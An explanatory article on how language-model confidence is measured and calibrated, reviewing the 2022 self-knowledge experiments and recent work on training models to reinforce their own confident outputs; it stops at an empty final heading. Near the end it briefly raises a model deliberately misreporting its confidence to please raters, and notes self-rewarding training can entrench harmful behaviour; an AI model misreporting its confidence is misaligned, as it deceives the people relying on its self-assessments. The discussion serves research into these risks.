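# Calibration of language-model confidence, and whether confident outputs are safe to reinforce

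## Confidence, calibration and reinforcement

A language model computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is, and chatbots such as ChatGPT write replies by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities. The probabilities can also be used to measure the model's confidence in an answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models are close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Since 2025, several groups have trained models to favour their own confident outputs without anyone checking the answers. Some researchers see calibration as a reason to think this training is fairly harmless, while others expect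 it to reinforce a model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

### From tokens to confidence

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it turns the text so far into a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the program draws one, appends it and starts over. The probability of a whole output $y$, given a question $x$, is the product of the steps:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

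Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. A trajectory is one complete sampled output, including any reasoning the model writes before its final answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that the product of the token probabilities is the only kind of confidence that exists without being elicited. Ten tokens at 90% each give a product of 35%, so a long answer looks doubtful merely because it is long. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, $p(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, which gives 90% for the same ten tokens.

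Wording is the harder problem. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability of the one answer scatters over all of these. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, deal with this by sampling many outputs, reducing each to its bare answer and counting. If seven samples in ten come down to Paris, the confidence in Paris is 70%. The quantity they estimate is

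$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{y:\ \mathrm{ans}(y)=a}p(y\mid x),$$

the total probability of all trajectories, however phrased or reasoned, that end in the answer $a$. Agreement among samples costs many runs of the model per question. Of the measures taken from the model's own probabilities, though, it is probably the nearest to what a reader means by confidence in an answer.

Average token entropy ignores the answer altogether and looks at how spread out the probabilities were at each step. The entropy at step $t$ is

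$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})\,\log p(v\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely, so a low average over the trajectory counts as high confidence. An entropy isn't a probability of being right, and much of it may reflect open choices of phrasing. It can rank outputs, but nobody can say whether an entropy of 0.3 is "calibrated" without first converting it into a percentage.

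To measure P(True), Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and record the probability it assigns to "True". For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they train a small classifier on top of the model to predict, before it answers, whether it will answer the question correctly. The training target is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. The simplest method is to have the model write its confidence as a percentage. That percentage is generated text, and it can differ a good deal from the token probabilities.

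In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) show how much measured confidence depends on the method. They took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, kept each answer fixed, and changed only the text in front of it. The geometric-mean token confidence averaged 15% when the answer followed the bare question and 73% when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The ranking of the answers by confidence also changed. A confidence figure is therefore close to worthless without a description of how it was measured.

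### Calibration and discrimination

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat y$ for the model's answer, $\hat p$ for its confidence and $y$ for the correct answer. Calibration is perfect when

$$P(\hat y=y\mid \hat p=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, we expect 80 out of 100 answers it gives with 0.8 confidence to be right. Calibration is a property of the whole set of answers, so we can't use it to identify which 20 are wrong.

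With finite data nobody can check every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare, in each bin $B_m$, the average confidence with the share that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the gaps over $n$ answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends somewhat on how the predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECEs from different studies aren't always directly comparable.

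Discrimination is a separate matter: does the model give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones? The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outranks a randomly chosen wrong one,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(\hat p_{\text{right}}>\hat p_{\text{wrong}}),$$

with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order enters into it, so a model could halve all its confidences without moving the AUROC at all.

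The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950, takes in both. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and giving 50% to everything earns 0.25.

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right and four wrong. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 95% to its six right answers and 85% to its four wrong ones. Model C assigns 80% to five answers, four of which are right, and 40% to the other five, two of which are right.

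| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B: 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.37 | 1 | 0.29 |
| C: 80% or 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the four mistakes. Model B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but every answer it gives with 85% confidence is wrong. Its ECE is $0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.85=0.37$. Model C does tolerably at both calibration and separating right from wrong, and it has the best Brier score.

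The Brier score comes apart into pieces that show why. Group the answers by confidence, so that group $g$ holds a fraction $f_g$ of them, all with confidence $c_g$, and a share $h_g$ of that group is right. Let $h$ be the accuracy overall. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the following from a few lines of algebra:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\sum_g f_g\,(c_g-h_g)^2\;-\;\sum_g f_g\,(h_g-h)^2\;+\;h\,(1-h)$$

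The first term measures miscalibration, using the same gaps as the ECE but squaring them. The second term, often called resolution, is subtracted and rewards sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy. The third term depends only on accuracy and is 0.24 for all three models. Model A scores $0-0+0.24$, Model B $0.29-0.24+0.24$, and Model C $0-0.04+0.24$. Model A always repeats the overall rate, so in the terms of *Calibration in Context* (2026) it is calibrated but does not discriminate at all.

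*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.036 for confidence stated in words and 0.043 for a measure based on behavioural consensus. That difference is well within the noise, but the consensus measure had more than double the resolution. The two ECEs come from partly different sets of questions, which weakens the comparison a little. Still, a low ECE by itself is weak evidence that a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Public reports on models often don't include even an ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed those for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any.

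Temperature is the simplest tool for changing a model's confidence. It is a single positive number $T$ that reshapes the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ of the available options:

$$p_k^{(T)}=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j}p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ nothing changes. Two options at 80% and 20% become 67% and 33% at $T=2$, and 94% and 6% at $T=0.5$. As $T$ grows, the options' probabilities approach equality, and as it shrinks towards zero, the top option's probability approaches 100%. The order of the options never changes, so the model's first choice stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, distinguish two uses of temperature. People who generate text set it by hand to make the output more or less random. People who want calibration fit it to a set of questions with known answers, which can work very well. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of one image classifier from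 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting this one number. However, a higher temperature would pull Model B's 85% down towards an even split among the options but never below it, so the answers that are always wrong would keep a confidence well above zero.

### Reinforcement

Reinforcement turns scores into training. Much of the work on confident outputs uses a recipe from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), known as group relative policy optimization. The program samples several trajectories for one question, gives trajectory $i$ a score $r_i$, and measures that score against the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

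$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

It then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that fix how the model behaves. Leaving aside the safeguards that keep each step small, the adjustment is

$$\Delta\theta\ \propto\ \sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ makes trajectory $y_i$ more likely. The update makes trajectories that scored above the average, which have a positive $A_i$, more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If all the scores are equal, the question contributes nothing. The program sums these adjustments over a batch of questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), for instance, uses batches of 256 questions with 16 trajectories each. All the questions share one set of parameters, so what the model learns from one can change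 its answers to the rest.

The result then depends on where the scores come from. With an answer key, a trajectory scores 1 if its final answer matches the known solution and 0 if not. A proof checker or a set of software tests can be used in the same way. A majority-vote reward needs no answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) gives 1 to each trajectory whose answer matches the most frequent answer in the sample, and 0 to the others. Despite the name "majority", the winning answer may have far less than half the votes.

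Suppose a model produces eight trajectories for a sum. Five end in 12 and three in 15, and the right answer is 15. If rewards come from an answer key, the three correct trajectories each get an advantage of $A=+1.29$ and the five wrong ones get $-0.77$. If they come from a majority vote, the signs reverse, so the five wrong trajectories each get $+0.77$ and the three correct ones get $-1.29$. On any single question, a majority vote therefore gives the same rewards as an answer key if the most common answer is right, and otherwise reinforces a wrong one.

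A confidence reward skips the vote and computes each trajectory's score from the model's own probabilities. It might be the average log-probability of the tokens, or the average entropy with a minus sign in front:

$$r(y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H_t$$

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replace the answer key with a score of this kind and otherwise keep the same update. The score covers the written reasoning as well as the final answer, so if two trajectories both end in 15, one may become more likely and the other less. It also works for outputs such as essays, which have no short answer to compare, whereas a vote needs answers that a program can extract and match. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, treat votes and confidence scores as branches of one family, because both draw the reward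 entirely from the model and rely on the assumption that what the model favours tends to be correct.

Calibration appears to support this assumption. If a model is calibrated and 80% of its samples agree on an answer, that answer is right about four times in five, so a reward for agreement will favour the correct answer about that often. Whether this makes it safe to reinforce confident answers depends on what "safe" means, and it can mean at least three things. The first is that accuracy does not fall. It might fall if confident mistakes are rewarded too often, a bias that *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found in this sort of training. The second is that confidence stays trustworthy. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) argue that a model gets worse if it becomes more certain of its errors while its accuracy stays the same, and that accuracy tests would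 not reveal this. The third is that training does not entrench undesired behaviour. A majority vote favours whatever a model does most often, and *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this can strengthen harmful behaviour as readily as safe behaviour, depending on which dominates in the training prompts. Calibration compares confidence with correctness, so it does not bear directly on this third kind of safety.

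## What the 2022 self-knowledge experiments found

Much of the case for calibration goes back to experiments that Kadavath and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2022. They tested four language models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Almost all of their results concern base models, which have learned only to predict the next token of text. These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the chatbots people use now have all gone through further training. The results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use P(True) and P(IK), which come from this work.

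### Multiple choice

The clearest results are on multiple-choice questions. The team used BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks; MMLU, exam questions on 57 subjects; TruthfulQA, questions that invite popular misconceptions; LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning; and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension.

Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. Each prompt gave the question, then the options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, then the word "Answer:", so that the natural next token was a letter. The model's confidence in an option is the probability it gives to that letter. Using letters avoids the problem that the same answer, such as "George Washington", can be written in many ways. Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's default format, where the model has to write out its chosen answer in full.

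When the answer options were lettered, the largest model's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, even on TruthfulQA and on LogiQA, which was hard for it. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case. It also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples ("5-shot") rather than none. Across the BIG Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, so a model can be bad at a task and still give sensible probabilities on it.

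Two details of the method make these results a little less impressive than the calibration curves look. First, the curves pool the probabilities of all the options, and in a four-option question three of those belong to wrong answers, many of them easy to dismiss. The expected calibration error (ECE) is larger because it uses only the model's top choice. Second, the solved examples came from the test itself, and for BIG Bench from the same subtask, so the better figures assume that someone already has questions of the same kind with known answers.

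Choosing from a list only requires comparing the options. To test whether the models could also judge an option on its own, the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which became the correct answer whenever the option it replaced had been correct. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model gave the new option too little probability, and neither five nor twenty solved examples fixed this.

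Later models have the same weakness. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions in which "none of the above" had replaced the correct answer, and performance dropped by 30–50%. DeepSeek-V3's score, for instance, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. When the phrase replaced a wrong option instead, the models did about as well as before. Calibration on questions that list the correct answer doesn't carry over to questions that omit it. GPT-4o mini was much more likely to be wrong when the correct answer was missing, but its confidence, measured by token probability, fell by only about three percentage points on average.

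Asking about one answer at a time worked better. For each BIG Bench question, Kadavath and colleagues asked separately whether the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer were true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on these questions except near the ends of the scale, where it was overconfident. This is a problem for reinforcing confident outputs, because such training would most favour the outputs on which the model was overconfident.

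### P(True)

The true/false format let the team ask a model about its own answer. They first sampled an answer at temperature 1 to a question such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" They then gave the model a second prompt that repeated the question, showed the sampled answer under the label "Proposed Answer", and ended with a choice between (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to (A).

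Nothing in the second prompt marks the answer as the model's own. The model just sees some text and estimates whether it is correct.

The team tested this on trivia (TriviaQA), passages with a missing final word (LAMBADA), arithmetic, school maths word problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. With twenty examples, it was reasonably calibrated. The examples improved the AUROC much less. So the base models could already rank their answers fairly well, and the examples mostly taught them which probabilities to assign to those answers.

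It also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers, listed as "brainstormed ideas", before asking whether one of them was right. In the paper's example, about the third president of the United States, the list has Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model is asked about Monroe. This improved the Brier score on all the short-answer tasks but helped less with word problems and code. Presumably it helps because the model can see from the list how its guesses are distributed, in which case it can't help much when they all share one mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions and found that all three repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet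 5's eight.

The most practical result concerns filtering. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that checking was improving faster than answering. A little algebra shows what the gap depends on. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that pass the filter, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that pass. The accuracy of what gets through is

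$$\text{accuracy after filtering}=\frac{a\,t}{a\,t+(1-a)\,f}.$$

The benefit of filtering depends heavily on how often a model approves its own wrong answers. If a model is right 40% of the time and approves 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, keeping only the approved answers raises accuracy to 64%. If it approves 60% of its wrong answers, accuracy rises only to 47%.

Newer models do worse at checking their own answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the same gain from checking for 37 models on nine sets of tasks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different model family, and more accurate models gained no more from self-checking than less accurate ones. In the Qwen families, training for reasoning made the models more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Part of the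 explanation may be harmless, since Qwen3 models already check themselves while solving in 96% of their outputs, which leaves a second check with little to find. Still, the 2022 finding that checking improves faster than answering seems specific to base models of that period.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, but smaller models' answers were always easier to judge, so a large model had more trouble with its own answers than with a small model's. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that it may be overconfident about them. A simpler explanation is that small models may make cruder mistakes. The pattern held for judges of all sizes, and even the smallest model found its own answers the easiest to judge. Lu and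 colleagues' later comparison across model families is better evidence that models are biased towards their own answers. They found that a model accepts more wrong answers the more they resemble what it would have written.

P(True) still works tolerably well on recent chatbots, at least for trivia. Meyer and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they asked the models to state P(True) as a number. The AUROC was 0.92 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 5. Calibration was less even. DeepSeek's average P(True) was 78%, although 91% of its answers were correct. When the researchers reworded the request but kept the answer fixed, P(True) crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers. These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors, but they fit the 2022 pattern, in which P(True) ranked answers well and its absolute values were less reliable.

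### Loss and entropy

An appendix to the 2022 paper tests some simpler signals that are close to the confidence rewards used in later training. One is the model's average loss per token on its own answer. This is minus the logarithm of the geometric-mean token probability, so the two measures rank answers identically. The loss was somewhat useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Another is the entropy of the model's answers to a question $Q$, which the team estimated from 200 samples:

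$$H(A\mid Q)=\mathbb{E}_{A}\Bigl[-\sum_i\log p(a_i\mid Q,\,a_{<i})\Bigr]$$

Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th token of a sampled answer $A$. The idea was that a model that has learned the answer will keep giving it, while one that hasn't will give a different answer each time. On TriviaQA, the questions the model got right did have lower entropy on average.

On programming tasks, the entropy signal got worse as the models got bigger. Larger models solved harder problems, but they also wrote many different correct programs, and this variety raised the entropy. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer, especially for larger models. The appendix evaluates all these signals only for discrimination, so the paper's evidence for calibration covers lettered options, P(True) and P(IK), but not the entropy of whole outputs.

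### P(IK)

Unlike P(True), P(IK) is about the question rather than a particular answer. It is produced by a classifier, a small extra output layer (or "head") that takes the model's internal state at the last token of the question as input and returns a probability.

To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and marked each against the reference answer. If 20 were correct, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 copies labelled "I don't know". They then trained the head and the whole model together to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For a question with $k$ correct answers out of 30, the loss per copy is

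$$L(p)=-\frac{k}{30}\log p-\Bigl(1-\frac{k}{30}\Bigr)\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p=k/30$, so the best prediction is the share of samples that were correct. The training directly optimizes for calibration, and the large models were very well calibrated on TriviaQA questions held out from training.

That target can be high even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The researcher Owain Evans suggested the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. About three quarters of those numbers are composite, so a model that picks at random would have a P(IK) of about 0.75 even if it didn't know what "composite" means.

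In the harder test, the team measured transfer between tasks. They trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks together, then tested both on all five tasks. For the scores below, they counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were correct.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on four tasks |
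|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Arithmetic shows ranking carrying over without calibration. The trivia-trained model separated the sums it could do from those it couldn't almost perfectly, yet its Brier score improved more than fourfold once arithmetic was in the training set. LAMBADA is the worst case. The trivia-trained model gave nearly every passage a low P(IK), and the resulting Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. On unfamiliar tasks the models were mostly underconfident. Training on four tasks helped on GSM8K, but it also turned underconfidence there into overconfidence. (The GSM8K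 Brier scores are somewhat flattering, since the model got most of those problems wrong and low guesses were usually safe.)

Later work on open models finds similar limits. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler predictor on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took a model's average internal state for questions it went on to answer correctly, subtracted the average for questions it got wrong, and scored new questions by how far their internal states lay along that direction. A direction learned from trivia also worked for questions about cities, birth years and simple sums, but it was close to chance on GSM8K math problems. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports weaker transfer even between sets of factual questions. On Gemma-2-2b, the best predictor's AUROC fell from 0.81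 on trivia to 0.74 and 0.65 on two other sets.

P(IK) did rise when the prompt included relevant information. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, even though the training had used only bare questions without source material. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised P(IK) on average, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the fact is easier to find in a short text.

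Hints for GSM8K problems had a similar effect. P(IK) rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution, and fell when the hint came from a different problem. Worked solutions that ended in a wrong answer produced lower scores than correct ones, but Kadavath and colleagues describe the models as "partially fooled" by them. This weakness matters for reasoning models because they write a long argument before answering, and that argument may be wrong.

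The team also tried having the model state P(IK) in words, as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and set the method aside. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, later put this kind of question to chatbots that had no special training for it. Models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated their probability of success before each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated it, though most ranked the tasks better than chance.

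### Self-knowledge or difficulty?

A model might give a high P(IK) because it knows the answer or merely because the question is easy. To test which, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text. They trained each to predict its own success, then looked only at the trivia questions that exactly one model got right (650 for model A and 826 for model B). If P(IK) tracked difficulty alone, a model's average P(IK) should not depend on which of the two had answered correctly.

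| Which model answered correctly | Mean P(IK) of model A | Mean P(IK) of model B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B alone | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right itself, but only by about six percentage points. That difference is small compared with the wide gap a perfect predictor would show on these questions.

A second test swapped the training data, so each model also learned to predict the other's success. Training that started from B predicted B's results better than training that started from A (AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846). The starting model made no difference in predicting A's results (0.863 either way). "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" calls these findings mixed but encouraging, which seems about right.

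In one follow-up, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict each other's success on MMLU as well as their own. Without seeing the answers, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The researchers concluded that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

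Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, objected that such a test can hide self-knowledge because models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions. Their three models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. When they looked only at questions where the models disagreed, as the 2022 test had, predictors that read a model's own internal state beat those that read another model's by around 5% on factual questions. They found no advantage on maths questions.

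These results suggest that P(IK) mostly captures how difficult a question is, with a small amount of self-knowledge for facts, so the phrase "know what they know" in the paper's title overstates the findings. P(IK) can still be useful, because an estimate of difficulty can be perfectly calibrated without introspection.

### The model trained on human feedback

Only one short experiment in the 2022 paper used a post-trained model, a "helpful and harmless" assistant made from the same base models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the training method. People compare pairs of replies, a second model (the preference model) is trained on those comparisons to score replies, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce replies with high scores.

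The assistant's token probabilities were badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues did not find this surprising, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. The preference model that supplied the reward was fairly well calibrated as a predictor of human choices, even though the assistant was not calibrated on its answers. When one reply scored $\Delta$ higher than another, people preferred it at a rate close to $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, the probability implied by the scores.

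Applying a temperature of 2.5 to the assistant's probabilities largely fixed calibration on three sets of questions. With two options, this turns 95% into 76% and 99% into 86%. The same temperature worked for all three sets, which suggests that the training had mostly sharpened the probabilities by a common factor and left the information in them intact. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" presents this as a quick experiment that offers some hope, and warns that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature couldn't undo.

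There is now some evidence for and against that warning. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, had six instruction-tuned models decide whether to flag harmful content. All six were overconfident, and fitting one temperature per model cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on checked answers stated its confidence on medical questions, and the best temperature was about 48. That temperature compresses stated confidences of 50% to 100% into a range of 50% to 62%, so it lowers the average mainly by making all the values nearly the same. This doesn't directly refute the 2022 result, because that repair was applied to token probabilities rather than stated confidence.

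### What the authors left open

Kadavath and colleagues expected models with further training to be less well calibrated than base models, and thought some of their methods might work less well on such models. Later work supports the first expectation. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are calibrated over sampled short answers, but that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning breaks this calibration.

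Another limit is that the experiments can't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". A base model learns to imitate human writing, so if most people who write about a subject share a mistake, the model can learn to repeat it with high confidence. Its answer would even count as correct if the people who wrote the answer key shared the mistake. The distinction will matter more as AI systems come to know things that people don't, and the researchers say they would eventually like to train systems that recognise it.

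The experiments also leave out deception. A model that had learned to please human raters might misreport its own confidence on purpose, in which case the trend towards better self-evaluation in larger models would no longer be reassuring. Finally, the tests of sampled answers covered only a few datasets, all with answers a program could check.

The most important limit for the question of reinforcement is that the team never trained a model to favour its own confident outputs or measured the effects of doing so, though they hoped their results could help "bootstrap more extensive forms of self or intermodel supervision". The training for P(IK) used answers they had marked against a key, and the assistant's reward came from a model of human preferences. The paper supports one premise of the safety argument, that a base model's confidence can match its accuracy under the right conditions,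 but it does not test whether reinforcing confident outputs is safe.

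## The case for reinforcing confident outputs

In 2025 several groups trained models to favour their own confident outputs, which the 2022 study had not done. Most of them explain in only a sentence or two why this should work. The argument below is reconstructed from those sentences, in the strongest form they allow. None of the papers derives the whole argument from Kadavath and colleagues' results.

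1. Confidence tracks correctness: the more confidence a model has in an answer, the more likely the answer is to be right.
2. So the outputs a model favours are right more often than the outputs they would displace.
3. So moving probability towards the favoured outputs raises accuracy on average.
4. The higher the confidence, the fewer mistakes there are among the outputs that training reinforces.

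If all this holds, a model can improve without an answer key, and the risk is smallest where its confidence is highest.

In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) use calibration to link confidence to correctness. They write that in a well-calibrated model, confidence in an answer goes with the presence of reasoning, which leads to better answers. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the 2022 study because it uses that study's P(True) as a training signal. Jang, Jang and colleagues describe earlier methods as assuming that high-confidence answers tend to be accurate and that the reasoning behind them is therefore reliable. They accept the first assumption but dispute the second.

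In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) recommend that, for subjects a model already knows well, training concentrate on tokens of medium and high probability. They reason that pretrained models are "reasonably well-calibrated", so these tokens are more likely to be correct. The idea that shifting probability is enough to raise accuracy comes from Agarwal and colleagues' work on minimizing entropy. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), instruction-tuned models already have reasoning abilities that they underuse, and concentrating probability on their most confident outputs brings these out.

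Support for the last step is more mixed. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes a method that drops questions on which the model's answers vary too much, because the model's predictions on them are unreliable. But it also drops questions on which the answers vary too little, since a model can be confidently wrong.

### What perfect calibration guarantees

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a perfectly calibrated model gives its favourite a probability of $p$, where $p$ is at least 0.5. Over many such questions the favourite is right a share $p$ of the time. If we sample from the model, it gives the favourite with probability $p$ and the other answer with probability $1-p$, so its accuracy is

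$$p\cdot p+(1-p)(1-p)=p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

If training pushes the model until it always gives its favourite, its accuracy is simply $p$. The gain is

$$p-p^2-(1-p)^2=(2p-1)(1-p),$$

which is never negative. So in this simple case the argument works: reinforcing a calibrated model's favourites can't lower its accuracy on average.

| Confidence in the favourite, $p$ | Accuracy when sampling | Gain from always choosing the favourite | Error locked in, $1-p$ |
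|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.9802 | 0.0098 | 0.01 |

The last column is the share of questions that the model always answers incorrectly after training. Before training, it sometimes answered these questions correctly, so a second or third sample might have found the right answer.

The gain is largest at $p=0.75$, where the model ends up permanently wrong on a quarter of the questions. At 0.99 it is permanently wrong on only one question in a hundred, but accuracy rises by less than one percentage point. Reinforcement is safest where there is least to gain. The gain is also always smaller than the error locked in, since it equals that error multiplied by $2p-1$. (A defender could reply that at 0.99 the error rate nearly halves, from 1.98% to 1%, which is fair, though few people would set up a training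 run for it.)

The guarantee extends to questions with many possible answers, as long as the probability of every answer is calibrated, not just that of the most likely one. A sampled answer is then correct with probability $\sum_a p(a\mid x)^2$, which can't exceed the probability of the most likely answer. But even the most likely answer may usually be wrong. If one answer has a probability of 20% and eight others have 10% each, always choosing the most likely answer raises accuracy from 12% to 20% and leaves the model permanently wrong on 80% of such questions.

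What if the model isn't calibrated? Say it gives its favourite a probability of $p$, but the favourite is right a share $h$ of the time. With two possible answers, the gain becomes

$$h-\bigl[p\,h+(1-p)(1-h)\bigr]=(2h-1)(1-p).$$

This is positive whenever $h$ is above one half, so accuracy rises as long as the favourite is right more often than the alternative. We need calibration to judge from the model's confidence how many mistakes become permanent. A model that claims 90% and is right 60% of the time still gains two percentage points, but it locks in an error rate of 40%, where its confidence suggested 10%.

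These formulas treat each question separately, but in actual training all questions share the same parameters. Under the formulas, a trained model can at best match the accuracy of its most likely answers before training, which is roughly what people get by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. Yet Zuo and colleagues report that models trained on majority votes can exceed the accuracy of the votes. Training on one question must sometimes improve answers to others, and calibration does not explain how.

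### How the methods measure confidence

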